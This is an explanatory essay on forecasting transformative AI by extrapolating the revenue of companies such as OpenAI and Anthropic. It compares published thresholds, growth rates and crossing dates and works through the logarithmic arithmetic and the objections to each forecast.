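# How the choice of revenue threshold shifts extrapolated dates of transformative AI

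## What does it mean to extrapolate AI revenue to a date?

Revenue extrapolation is a way to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some forecasters take the current revenue of AI companies, assume it will keep growing in some regular way, and calculate when it will reach a level they think would indicate transformative AI. They use revenue because there is no direct measure of how close such a change is. Revenue is reported in dollars several times a year, and it reflects what customers will pay AI to do.

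To extrapolate AI revenue to a date, a forecaster chooses a starting revenue, a growth pattern and a threshold. Choosing the starting revenue means deciding whose sales count and as of when. The growth pattern may be constant, slowing or speeding up. The threshold is the yearly revenue that the forecaster takes to signal transformative AI. These choices determine the crossing date, when extrapolated revenue reaches the threshold, so two people who disagree about the date must disagree about at least one choice.

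*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, runs a calculation of this kind. It starts from the combined revenue of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. That revenue was roughly $100 billion a year in August 2026. If it tripled every year, it would match world GDP, the combined yearly output of all countries, in about six years. The paper calls this calculation very naive and does not offer it as a forecast. It draws the narrower conclusion that either growth will slow within six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy by then.

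### Turning multiplication into years

The growth factor is the number that revenue is multiplied by over a year. A growth factor of 3× means that revenue triples, which is 200% growth. If the growth factor never changes, revenue grows exponentially.

If a company's yearly revenue is $10 billion and triples every year, it will reach $30 billion after one year, $90 billion after two, $270 billion after three and $810 billion after four. It will pass $1 trillion, a 100-fold rise, during the fifth year. Logarithms give a more exact date. Each tripling adds ln 3 = 1.10 to the natural logarithm of revenue, and a 100-fold rise adds ln 100 = 4.61. Dividing 4.61 by 1.10 gives 4.2 years.

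The amount added each year is the growth rate, written *g*. It is the natural logarithm of the growth factor, so 3× a year is *g* = 1.10. For constant growth the general rule is:

years to threshold = ln(threshold ÷ starting revenue) ÷ *g*

The formula depends on the threshold and starting revenue only through the logarithm of their ratio, so small errors in either change the crossing date little. If revenue triples each year, a starting figure that is 10% too low makes the date only about a month too late. This helps because the starting figure is imprecise.

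### The starting revenue

AI companies and the reporters who cover them usually give a run rate (also called annualized revenue), which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the period scaled up may be a quarter, a month or even a single day.

A run rate can be far above the revenue a company has booked. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.2 billion over the first nine months of the year, but reported a run rate of about $81 billion as of 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), which covers the company's filing with the US securities regulator. The figures are compatible, since four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, and the middle of that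 quarter fell two months before the middle of the period behind the October run rate. If revenue grows 3× a year, it grows 1.2× in two months, which alone would lift $68 billion to about $82 billion.

If revenue grows steadily by 3× a year, sales over the past twelve months total only 61% of the current run rate. Revenue booked over a full year therefore reaches the same dollar threshold about five and a half months later than the run rate does.

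According to an unnamed source cited by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews and quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13 (which covers 364 days), then adding 12 times one month of subscription revenue. The filing describes the same two revenue streams. Because the usage figure is multiplied by 13, four unusually busy weeks can inflate the run rate. Anthropic cautions that the measure is neither a forecast nor revenue under GAAP, the standard US accounting rules.

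OpenAI's figure is less certain. Its run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini cites. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* likewise reports that OpenAI told investors its September figure was almost $50 billion. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the number.

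The companies also differ in how they record sales through partners, mainly the cloud providers that resell their models. In an example from *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an Anthropic service. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both treatments comply with GAAP. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor whom Mills consulted, attributes the difference to how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

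The method a company uses to count revenue can change the total by billions of dollars. In September 2026 several news outlets reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $70 billion. Mills later learned that this figure had been restated using Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two companies on the same basis. Under OpenAI's own method, the figure is $50 billion.

Adding Anthropic's $81 billion to OpenAI's $50 billion gives $131 billion, but the two companies count revenue differently. Under Anthropic's method, OpenAI's revenue would be $70 billion and the total about $151 billion. Using OpenAI's method for both requires a guess about Anthropic's revenue. If the method reduced Anthropic's revenue in the same proportion as OpenAI's, the total would be about $108 billion. The true proportion may well differ, since the companies may sell different amounts through partners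 or on different terms. Still, revenue that triples every year would grow from $108 billion to $151 billion in less than four months.

Anthropic's figure is also a month older than OpenAI's. Another month of growth at 3× a year would have added nearly $8 billion to it and moved the crossing date by less than three weeks. The choice of companies matters more. You and Bye cite an estimate by the publication Exponential View that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026, nearly twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Starting from the whole market would bring a crossing date forward by about seven months.

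### The reference case

The reference case rounds the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic down slightly, to $130 billion on 1 December 2026. Revenue grows at first by 3× a year (*g* = 1.10), a pace that doubles it about every seven and a half months.

The 3× starting rate is a round number used for illustration, not a forecast. It is close to the two companies' growth in 2024, below their growth in 2025 and far above OpenAI's growth since September. The rate may then hold, fall or rise, and the crossing dates depend heavily on which happens.

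### The ladder of thresholds

The thresholds span three orders of magnitude. The table compares them with world GDP, rounded to $120 trillion, and with the starting revenue in the reference case.

| Threshold (yearly revenue) | Share of world GDP | Multiple of $130 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.08% | 0.77 |
| $1 trillion | 0.8% | 7.7 |
| $6 trillion | 5% | 46 |
| $10 trillion | 8% | 77 |
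| $120 trillion | 100% | 923 |

The $120 trillion figure is a little out of date. It is close to world GDP in 2025, which was $118.2 trillion in the IMF's April *Statistical Appendix* (2026) and $118.4 trillion in the World Bank series behind FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026). For 2026, the IMF projected $126.3 trillion in April. Its October forecasts, which supply the data for Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), raise that to just over $128 trillion. Using $128 trillion would raise a 5% threshold from $6 trillion to $6.4 trillion. Revenue growing 3× a year would reach the higher threshold three weeks later.

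A threshold defined as a share of GDP also rises as GDP grows. The IMF projected in April that world output would reach $158.4 trillion in 2031, when 5% would be $7.9 trillion. This growth delays the extrapolated date slightly if revenue triples every year, and by more if revenue growth slows, because GDP then has longer to grow before revenue reaches the threshold. The reference case keeps every threshold fixed in dollars.

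The percentages compare the size of AI revenue with GDP, but they don't measure AI companies' share of world output. GDP counts value added, which is the worth of what a firm produces minus what it buys from others, while revenue counts the full price of every sale. An AI company that spends most of its income on computing therefore has much less value added than revenue. A customer may also gain far more from a model than it pays for it, and the AI company's sales don't include that surplus. You and Bye leave the exact relation between AI revenue and GDP open. They claim only that a new industry earning more than $10 trillion a year would have a dramatic effect on the world, which is hard to dispute.

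### The threshold already behind us

Revenue has already passed the lowest threshold, $100 billion. According to You and Bye, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, crossing the threshold that summer.

The month of the crossing is less certain than the crossing itself. The August total combines about $65 billion from Anthropic with just over $40 billion from OpenAI, and each company uses its own accounting method. If Anthropic's part shrank by the proportion guessed above, the August total would fall below $90 billion and the crossing would move into the autumn. If a forecaster meant $100 billion of booked sales over twelve months, the crossing has not happened yet and, at the reference case's growth rate, will happen in early 2027. All of these readings put the crossing within a few months of today.

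So anyone who took a $100 billion run rate to signal transformative AI has to account for its being reached in 2026. The claim that transformative AI has already arrived is difficult to reconcile with the definition. In August the two companies' revenue was less than a thousandth of world GDP, and the IMF's April projections had world output growing by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2027, slightly slower than the 3.4% of 2025. Those projections predate the crossing and could prove wrong, but growth in the middle of a second industrial revolution ought to look more unusual.

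The more natural response is to admit that $100 billion was too low and choose a higher threshold. Learning from a failed marker is legitimate, but the next threshold in the table is ten times higher, which makes the date about two years later if revenue grows 3× a year, and much later if growth slows. And if a forecaster raises the threshold whenever revenue reaches it, no evidence could count against the forecast. The forecaster needs a reason for the new threshold that would have ruled out $100 billion even before August 2026.

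A forecaster might instead keep the $100 billion threshold and treat it as an early sign, with transformative AI following some years later. This is coherent, but it adds a fourth choice to the method, the delay between the signal and the event. Revenue data cannot show how long that delay is, and without an estimate of it, the crossing in August 2026 does not give a date for transformative AI.

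## Which revenue thresholds have forecasters used, and why?

Forecasters have mostly justified their thresholds in one of two ways. Some choose a share of the world economy so large that AI companies could earn it only if AI had already changed the world. Others estimate the value of the work that AI would take over, then calculate how much AI companies would earn from it.

### Thresholds based on the size of the economy

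The simplest method extends AI revenue until it makes up most of world GDP. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, does this in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In December 2025 the group put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1× annually. At that pace, revenue would rise 5,000-fold in 6.0 years, reaching $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The starting figure was probably too low, since You and Bye give $30 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone. Starting from $30 billion would make the date about three and a half months earlier.

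The AI Futures Project admits that there is something silly about extrapolating revenue, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. It still gives the result some weight, reasoning that AI might be an exception because it could in principle do everything. It prefers to extrapolate what AI systems can do, partly because it is unclear what revenue would correspond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do almost everything.

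You and Bye's naive calculation also uses the size of the world economy as a threshold, which they estimate would be reached in "about six years". That is slightly short, as $105 billion tripling every year would take 6.4 years to reach $120 trillion, or until January 2033. They also note that, at the same pace, the top AI companies are one to two years from matching the largest technology companies and less than four years from matching the annual growth of the world economy. The IMF's April projections had world output rising by about $8 trillion in 2026, and revenue tripling from $105 billion would reach that level in just under four years.

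Early in 2026 the forecaster Thomas Larsen proposed a range of thresholds, expecting the leading AI company to earn between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives. Larsen bases the upper limit on the size of the economy. If one company earned about a tenth of current world GDP, Larsen reasons, the whole AI industry would probably earn 50–100% of current world GDP, and AGI would probably exist by then. The lower limit has a weaker basis. Larsen doesn't go below $100 billion because AGI in 2026 seemed unlikely, so that limit can't also be used as evidence against AGI in 2026.

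The reasoning behind the upper limit also overstates the industry's share of world GDP. Anthropic had only about a third of the generative AI market, according to the August figures in You and Bye. If the leader kept that share, $10 trillion in revenue for one company would mean about $30 trillion for the industry, or a quarter of world GDP. Adding the sales of chipmakers and cloud providers would raise the total but count many of the same dollars twice. A quarter of world GDP would still be extraordinary, so the correction weakens the case for $10 trillion but doesn't refute it.

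Larsen's dates come from extrapolating Anthropic's revenue from $10 billion at the end of 2025. At 10× growth a year, revenue reaches $100 billion at the end of 2026, $1 trillion at the end of 2027 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) puts the actual starting figure at $9 billion, which delays each date by a little over two weeks.

The growth factor matters more. Anthropic said in February that its run rate had grown more than 10× in each of the past three years (quoted in Willison, 2026). Epoch AI also found growth of 10× a year since the company passed $1 billion, but only 7× a year since July 2025. At 7×, Anthropic would reach $10 trillion in August 2029. Growth then picked up again, and the company's run rate at the end of October 2026 was $81 billion, well above the $61 billion that 10× growth would have produced.

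Larsen's lower threshold applies to a single company, so OpenAI and Anthropic did not meet it when their combined revenue crossed that level in August. Anthropic would reach $100 billion on its own in January 2027 if its revenue grew 3× a year from October.

### Thresholds based on the value of work

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated how much revenue AI companies would be earning when AI accounts for 20% of US GDP, or about $6 trillion a year. He guesses that AI adds ten dollars to GDP for every dollar these companies earn, because customers keep most of the benefit. That would put the threshold at $600 billion a year.

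Greenblatt expected AI companies to earn about $20 billion in 2025 and assumed that half of it came from the US. At 3× growth a year, that $10 billion would reach $600 billion in 3.7 years. This matches Greenblatt's date of early to mid-2029, so the $600 billion refers to US revenue. If the US share stayed at half, worldwide revenue would be $1.2 trillion by then. Treating the $600 billion as worldwide revenue and starting from $20 billion would give a date in 2028.

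The tenfold multiplier is the least certain number in the calculation. Greenblatt acknowledges that three or five might be more accurate, because AI companies may keep more of the value or much of it may not show up in GDP. Using five doubles the threshold and delays the extrapolated date by about eight months, while using three raises the threshold to $2 trillion and adds 13 months.

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil 2025) bases its threshold on wages. Its milestone is full automation of remote work, meaning AI can do every job that people can do from home. Labor receives about 60% of US GDP, and Erdil cites Dingel and Neiman's estimate that these jobs account for 46% of US wages. Erdil calculates from these figures that the jobs pay $7.4 trillion a year in the US. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion, which Erdil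 lowers to $20 trillion because fewer jobs elsewhere can be done remotely. This last adjustment is a rough judgment, and it changes the answer more than any imprecision in the earlier steps.

Erdil extrapolated the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia to get a date. As a public company, Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter, and it sells to large technology companies as well as AI labs. Erdil found that without a slowdown, Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion in 7 to 8 years, between spring 2032 and spring 2033. Erdil put spending on Nvidia's chips at about $100 billion in 2024. Growing from that to $20 trillion would take 7.6 doublings, so the forecast amounts to roughly one doubling a year. Erdil considers steady growth unrealistic and expects a slowdown to push the date much later.

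A commenter on Schubert's *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), an essay about how soon human-level AI might arrive, made a shorter calculation of the same kind. The commenter valued the world's knowledge work at $35 trillion a year and assumed that AI is worth six times its revenue, which gives a threshold of about $6 trillion. Both figures came from an AI model, and the commenter gave no further source. Because businesses take time to adopt new technology, the commenter would treat revenue of $1–3 trillion, if growing strongly, as fairly strong evidence of AGI or transformative AI.

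### How the forecasts differ

The five published extrapolations have thresholds that span a factor of about a thousand.

| Forecast | Threshold (yearly revenue) | Whose revenue | Growth per year | Date | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen, early 2026 | $100 billion to $10 trillion | Leading AI company | 10× | End of 2026 to end of 2028 | AGI, defined by AI's role in AI research |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | $600 billion | AI companies, US sales | 3× | Early to middle 2029 | AI accounts for 20% of US GDP |
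| Erdil, April 2025 | $20 trillion | Nvidia | About 2× | 2032 to 2033 | AI can do all remote work |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | $100 trillion | Frontier AI companies | 4.1× | End of 2031 | AGI, loosely defined |
| You and Bye, August 2026 | About $120 trillion | OpenAI and Anthropic | 3× | 2032 to 2033 | AI revenue matches the world economy |

Larsen and Erdil are dating different events. Larsen counts AI as AGI once removing the AI systems would slow AI research more than removing the humans. An AI company could reach that point inside its own laboratories while most of the economy still ran as before. Erdil's milestone requires AI to be able to do all the remote work in the economy. Larsen's date of 2028 and Erdil's much later date could therefore both be right.

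Greenblatt and Erdil make very different assumptions about how much of AI's value its sellers keep. Erdil sets the revenue threshold equal to the wages of the jobs that AI could do. Greenblatt assumes AI companies earn a tenth of what they add to GDP, a multiplier of ten. Applying that multiplier to Erdil's $20 trillion threshold would lower it to $2 trillion, and revenue doubling once a year would reach it 3.3 years sooner. Competition is a reason to expect a multiplier above one, since rivals selling similar models push prices down toward costs. But neither forecaster measures the multiplier, so the tenfold difference in the threshold depends largely on a guess.

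The date also depends on whose revenue forecasters count. Nvidia's sales in 2025 were several times those of the AI companies, because customers buy chips before they earn money from them, but AI company revenue was growing faster. If AI companies started from Greenblatt's figure of $20 billion and tripled their revenue each year, as he assumes, they would reach Erdil's $20 trillion in 6.3 years, compared with the 7.6 years calculated for Nvidia.

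Larsen's 10× growth is the boldest assumption in the table, and Larsen expects it to slow. One respondent estimated that Anthropic's computing capacity would only about triple in 2027, so 10× growth would require the company to earn about three times as much from each unit of computing. If capacity tripled every year, revenue per unit would have to rise 37-fold over the three years to the end of 2028. By contrast, Erdil estimated in April 2025 that the industry's annual revenue per chip had stayed fairly constant since the launch of ChatGPT, at about $10,000 for each equivalent of an H100, a widely used Nvidia processor. Anthropic's run rate then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, probably too fast for new chips alone to explain. This suggests that revenue per chip can rise, but a 37-fold rise would be far larger.

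### Is $100 billion too low?

Larsen's argument drew several objections. One critic pointed out that Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota $330 billion, and that neither is close to AGI. The critic wanted a threshold of at least $1 trillion, preferably nearer $10 trillion.

Someone else replied that Walmart's revenue shows how much of people's existing spending it has captured. If its sales doubled, they argued, it would probably have taken customers from other shops, while AI companies are selling something new. This is a fair reason not to compare an AI company with a retailer, although some AI spending also replaces existing spending on other software or on contractors. Another reason is that most of Walmart's revenue goes straight to its suppliers.

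Earlier technologies make a better comparison. In the comments on Schubert's essay, Josh You puts the yearly revenue of the leading companies in industries such as the internet and smartphones at around $1 trillion, and expects AI to become much bigger than that. Few people would put smartphones on the scale of the industrial revolution, so $1 trillion is probably too low a threshold as well, unless AI revenue is still growing very fast when it reaches that level.

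The objection to $100 billion is therefore sound, but accepting it changes the dates little at Larsen's growth rate. Raising the lower limit to $1 trillion moves the early end of the range from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027 and does not change the late end.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Another critic called Larsen's reasoning circular and compared it to a forecast about a puppy that has doubled in size in a few weeks. At that rate, it will outgrow Clifford, the giant red dog of the children's books. Only a mutant could grow that large, so the puppy must be a mutant.

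The critic then argued more carefully that if a company can reach $10 trillion in revenue only by building AGI, every future in which it reaches $10 trillion already includes AGI. Anyone who thinks AGI is 20 years away will also think that $10 trillion is far away. A revenue trend on course for $10 trillion gives that person no reason to change their mind, because they expect the trend to break.

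One defender answered that puppies reliably stop growing, whereas there is an obvious case that AI could in principle do everything people do in the economy. The critic agreed that the analogy fails there but still objected to the reasoning. Another defender said the argument is about how fast AI is improving, as measured by revenue. Without the word AGI, the argument is that Claude will take over large parts of the economy within a few years if revenue keeps growing as it has. The critic said this was the edit they wanted.

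Schubert's essay argues that very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically, and that people who expect such a slowdown should have to show why. Yarrow Bouchard replied in the comments that a trend needs a causal explanation before anyone extends it, because growth, like a car's acceleration, can't be assumed to continue indefinitely.

A comment on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* also uses the example of Jersey Mike's, an American sandwich chain whose revenue grew from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025. According to the comment, growth of 15% a year would take the chain's revenue to $36.7 trillion in 30 years, more than the US economy, and nobody would conclude that it was about to invent AGI. The arithmetic is wrong, because 30 years of 15% growth multiplies revenue by 66, to about $280 billion. The chain would need more than 60 years to overtake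 the US economy.

The mistake doesn't affect the logic, but it makes the two cases look more alike than they are. The sandwich trend would have to last about 20 times as long as its three years of data, while Anthropic's would only have to last about as long again as it already has to reach Larsen's upper threshold. Another commenter cited Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. Critics pointed out that it is a weak guide, but it does favor a three-year extrapolation over a 60-year one. It gives less support to the calculations that run for six years, until AI revenue is as large as the world economy.

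The circularity objection is right about the future part of the trend, because revenue of $10 trillion that nobody has observed can't be evidence for anything. But past revenue growth is evidence for transformative AI if such growth is more likely when transformative AI is coming than when it isn't. This evidence was weak at a run rate of $9 billion, because a successful but ordinary software product can earn that much. It gets stronger each time revenue multiplies again without a slowdown, since fewer ordinary products could explain the growth.

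But an extrapolation to $10 trillion also depends on growth that hasn't happened. AI not much better than today's might take a company from $100 billion to $1 trillion in revenue. To grow tenfold again, the company would probably need the advances that the forecast is supposed to predict, so past revenue gives the least support to the part of the trend that matters most. A forecaster needs another reason to expect those advances, such as measured progress in what AI systems can do.

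### Could AI earn $10 trillion without being transformative?

The argument also depends on high revenue being a sign of AGI. One critic could imagine AI companies earning $10 trillion with systems only slightly better than today's, after another decade of adoption. The critic assumed that the world already spends around that much on engineering, medical advice, legal work and similar services. AI could be outstanding at these services and still poor at writing, comedy or physical work.

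A defender of the threshold replied that a company could earn $10 trillion only if nearly every industry used its AI and got a great deal of value from it. An AI with a serious weakness would be confined to jobs where the weakness didn't matter, and would earn far less. The critic's list is a good answer, because a few large professions might supply enough revenue even if the AI couldn't control robots or write good jokes. But the critic had to assume that one company faced little competition and could capture much of the value. If several companies sold similar models, prices would fall and the same work would bring in less.

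The defender conceded that AI not very different from today's might reach $10 trillion in revenue after a decade of adoption, and narrowed the claim to the next few years. If a company earned $10 trillion by 2029, there would have been too little time to build specialized products for every industry and for new firms to displace slow ones, so the AI would have to step directly into most professional jobs.

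You and Bye give some support to the concession. They expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stop improving, because more people and businesses would adopt the existing ones. They think AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry if progress stopped in August 2027, after taking combined revenue above $300 billion. They do not claim that it would reach $10 trillion, so the critic's scenario goes well beyond theirs.

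The concession weakens a forecast of AGI more than a forecast of transformative AI. An industry that earned 8% of today's world GDP by doing much of the world's engineering, medical and legal work might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, even if its systems could not do everything. A threshold of around $10 trillion therefore requires fewer assumptions in a forecast of transformative AI than in a forecast of AGI.

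High revenue could also arrive after the milestone. An AI company might use most of its computing power for its own research instead of selling it, reach AGI that way, and see revenue jump only later. Every threshold in the table could then give a date that is too late. This problem especially affects Larsen's milestone because it concerns AI research.

Slower revenue growth delays the date when a threshold is crossed and also makes crossing it weaker evidence of AGI. Reaching $10 trillion in 2029 would be strong evidence that AI could do most professional work, while reaching it in 2040 might only mean that businesses had spent 14 years adopting systems much like today's.

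## How far apart do the dates fall if revenue keeps growing at a constant rate?

The published forecasts differ in threshold, growth rate and starting revenue, so their dates alone do not show how much the threshold matters. The three effects are easiest to separate when revenue grows at a constant exponential rate. Raising the threshold tenfold then delays the date by the same number of years, whether from $100 billion to $1 trillion or from $10 trillion to $100 trillion. If revenue triples every year, the delay is 2.1 years.

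### Deriving the delay

Call today's revenue *R*₀ and the threshold *K*. At a constant growth rate *g*, revenue will be *R*₀ × e^(*gt*) after *t* years. Setting this equal to *K* and solving for *t* gives the earlier rule for the waiting time:

*t* = ln(*K* ÷ *R*₀) ÷ *g*

Now take two thresholds, *K*₁ and a higher one, *K*₂. Subtracting one waiting time from the other makes *R*₀ cancel:

*t*₂ − *t*₁ = ln(*K*₂ ÷ *K*₁) ÷ *g*

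The gap between two crossing dates depends only on the ratio of the thresholds and the growth rate. If one threshold is ten times the other, the gap is ln 10 ÷ *g* years, where *g* is the continuous annual growth rate. If revenue triples every year, *g* is ln 3, or 1.10, and the gap is 2.30 ÷ 1.10 = 2.1 years.

You and Bye round this rule by treating tripling every year as growing about tenfold every two years, although two years of tripling give a ninefold rise. The rounding makes little difference over one tenfold step, but a thousandfold rise takes 6.3 years instead of six, which explains most of the difference between their "about six years" and the exact 6.4.

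### Dates in the reference case

The reference case starts with revenue of $130 billion on 1 December 2026 and assumes that it triples every year. Revenue then reaches $1 trillion, 7.7 times the starting level, after ln 7.7 ÷ ln 3 = 1.9 years, in October 2028. It reaches $6 trillion after 3.5 years and $10 trillion after 4.0.

The formula also gives dates for thresholds that revenue has already passed. For $100 billion, the ratio is below one, so its logarithm is negative and the crossing date falls about three months before the start, in early September 2026. This roughly agrees with reported figures, which put the crossing in the summer.

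The table gives the crossing dates for four growth factors, with the waiting time in years in brackets.

| Threshold | 2× a year | 3× a year | 4× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nov 2029 (2.9) | Oct 2028 (1.9) | May 2028 (1.5) | Oct 2027 (0.9) |
| $6 trillion | June 2032 (5.5) | May 2030 (3.5) | Sept 2029 (2.8) | July 2028 (1.7) |
| $10 trillion | March 2033 (6.3) | Nov 2030 (4.0) | Jan 2030 (3.1) | Oct 2028 (1.9) |
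| $120 trillion | Oct 2036 (9.9) | Feb 2033 (6.2) | Nov 2031 (4.9) | Nov 2029 (3.0) |
| Delay per tenfold step | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |

The columns span the growth factors in the published forecasts, from Erdil's 2× to Larsen's 10×.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project used a growth rate of 4.1× a year. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses 5–7× a year as the leading AI company's current growth rate, which falls between the rates in the last two columns. Anthropic had been growing 10× a year, but the group expects that to slow soon. At 5–7× a year, revenue takes 1.2 to 1.4 years to grow tenfold.

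The same update links revenue to what AI systems can do rather than to time. It finds that revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. If that relation holds, a tenfold higher threshold requires 15 more points, and the delay in years depends on how fast AI improves. The group estimates the current pace at 15 points a year, which would make the delay one year. The update's lower growth factor allows for other influences on revenue, such as the share of computing power that a company uses to serve customers.

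The growth rate can matter more than the threshold. With a $10 trillion threshold, slowing growth from 4× to 2× a year doubles the waiting time, because ln 4 is twice ln 2, and so delays the date by 3.1 years. At a constant 3× a year, the threshold would have to be 31 times higher to cause the same delay.

The growth factor also affects how precise a forecast appears to be. Larsen's highest threshold is 100 times the lowest, so if revenue grows 10× a year, the dates they give span only two years. They would span 4.2 years at 3× a year and 6.6 years at 2×. Larsen's narrow range therefore comes from assuming very fast growth, not from thresholds that are close together.

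### The published thresholds on one baseline

The next table uses each forecaster's threshold with the reference case's starting revenue and growth factor. Greenblatt's threshold is for US sales, so the table converts it to its worldwide equivalent, $1.2 trillion.

| Forecast | Threshold | Published date | Date in the reference case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen, lower limit | $100 billion | End of 2026 | Already passed |
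| Greenblatt | $1.2 trillion | Early to middle 2029 | December 2028 |
| Larsen, upper limit | $10 trillion | End of 2028 | November 2030 |
| Erdil | $20 trillion | 2032 to 2033 | July 2031 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | $100 trillion | End of 2031 | December 2032 |
| You and Bye | $120 trillion | 2032 to 2033 | February 2033 |

Excluding Larsen's lower limit, the thresholds differ by a factor of 100, which on its own would spread the recomputed dates over 4.2 years. The growth factors produce a similar spread. With the threshold fixed at $10 trillion, lowering the growth factor from 10× to 2× a year delays the crossing date by 4.4 years, from October 2028 to March 2033.

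These two sources of disagreement sometimes offset each other in the published dates. Larsen's upper threshold is eight times Greenblatt's, which would put Larsen's date almost two years later at the same growth rate. But Larsen's published date is slightly earlier, because 10× growth more than makes up for the higher threshold. Erdil's threshold is a fifth of the AI Futures Project's, which would put Erdil's date a year and a half earlier, but Erdil published the later date because Nvidia's revenue was growing more slowly. Someone who inferred the thresholds from the published dates alone would rank both pairs in the wrong order.

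For other pairs, the difference in thresholds accounts for most or all of the gap. Greenblatt assumes that revenue triples every year, as do You and Bye, so almost all of the gap between their dates comes from the hundredfold difference in their thresholds. The published dates for Larsen's upper limit and for You and Bye's threshold are about four years apart, and the difference in thresholds accounts for 2.3 of those years.

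The common baseline ignores whose revenue each forecaster had in mind. Larsen's thresholds apply to a single company, while the reference case adds the revenue of two. Anthropic's revenue alone would reach $10 trillion in March 2031, four months later than the date in the table, if it grew 3× a year from the $81 billion run rate that EconoTimes reported for the end of October. Erdil's threshold is for Nvidia's revenue, which is a cost to AI companies, so applying it to AI company revenue changes both its meaning and its date.

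### Errors in the threshold and in the starting revenue

Greenblatt says that a multiplier of three or five, instead of ten, would add about another year to the forecast. The formula gives 13 months for three and eight months for five, so that estimate is about right for three and a little long for five.

The delay would be the same for any milestone as long as revenue triples every year, because the check doesn't use the $600 billion threshold or the 20% share of GDP behind it. Greenblatt also applied the multiplier of ten to Erdil's milestone, which lowers the threshold to $2 trillion. Greenblatt estimated that revenue of $20 billion, tripling every year, would reach that threshold in a bit over four years, and the formula gives 4.2 years.

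An error in the starting revenue shifts the dates just as a change in the threshold does, because revenue and threshold enter the formula only as a ratio. Halving *R*₀ has the same effect as doubling *K*. Mills reports two figures for OpenAI's revenue, $50 billion and $70 billion. In a forecast about OpenAI alone, starting from the lower figure delays every crossing date by 3.7 months if revenue triples each year. Keeping the $70 billion but raising a $10 trillion threshold to $14 trillion would cause the same delay.

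A forecaster can count one company's revenue or the whole market's and get the same date by adjusting the threshold to match. If Anthropic keeps a third of the generative AI market, for example, the market will reach $30 trillion on the day Anthropic reaches $10 trillion. The date changes only if the forecaster switches to a broader measure of revenue without raising the threshold, or if market shares change.

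### Why the method looks robust

If revenue grows at a constant rate, even large errors in the revenue figure or the threshold change the date only slightly. At 3× a year, an error of a factor of two in either moves the date by less than eight months, and a tenfold error moves it by about two years. This makes the method attractive, because forecasters have little basis for choosing a threshold. Someone who can't decide between $1 trillion and $10 trillion can still narrow the date to a period of about two years, from late 2028 to late 2030.

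Errors in the growth rate, by contrast, shift the dates more for higher thresholds. The formula divides by *g*, so an error in *g* changes every waiting time by the same proportion, which adds up to more months when the wait is longer. If *g* is 10% lower than in the reference case, revenue grows 2.7× a year instead of 3×. That delays the $1 trillion date by two and a half months, the $10 trillion date by five months and the $120 trillion date by eight.

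OpenAI's recent results illustrate that an error in the growth rate can shift the dates far more than an error in the starting revenue. The company's run rate at the end of November was about 20% below its internal expectations, according to the report that Forlini cites. Had OpenAI met those expectations, its run rate would have been about $62 billion, and every date in the 3× column would be only about a month earlier. But the shortfall might also be a sign that growth is slowing, which a forecaster can't determine from the formula. If the combined growth of OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 3× to 2× a year and stayed there, the $10 trillion date would move back by 2.3 years.

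Raising the threshold delays the date only slightly if revenue keeps rising by ever larger amounts. In the reference case, revenue takes 1.9 years to grow from $130 billion to $1 trillion, an increase of $870 billion. Over the next 2.1 years it has to grow by $9 trillion. When revenue triples every year, two-thirds of the revenue at any crossing date was added in the previous year. Greenblatt points out that most of AI's contribution to the US economy would therefore arrive in the year before it reached 20% of GDP, so GDP would be growing by about 10% a year. AI revenue would have to rise by $80 trillion in the year before it reached the highest threshold, $120 trillion. That increase is two-thirds of everything the world now produces in a year.

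No revenue data cover that part of the curve. You and Bye put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024. It has since grown about 60-fold, or not quite two tenfold steps, and the yearly growth factor has varied even in that short time. Reaching $10 trillion would take nearly two more tenfold steps, and reaching $120 trillion would take three. The claim that each step will take 2.1 years rests entirely on the assumption that growth stays constant, and a more accurate figure for today's revenue would not support it.

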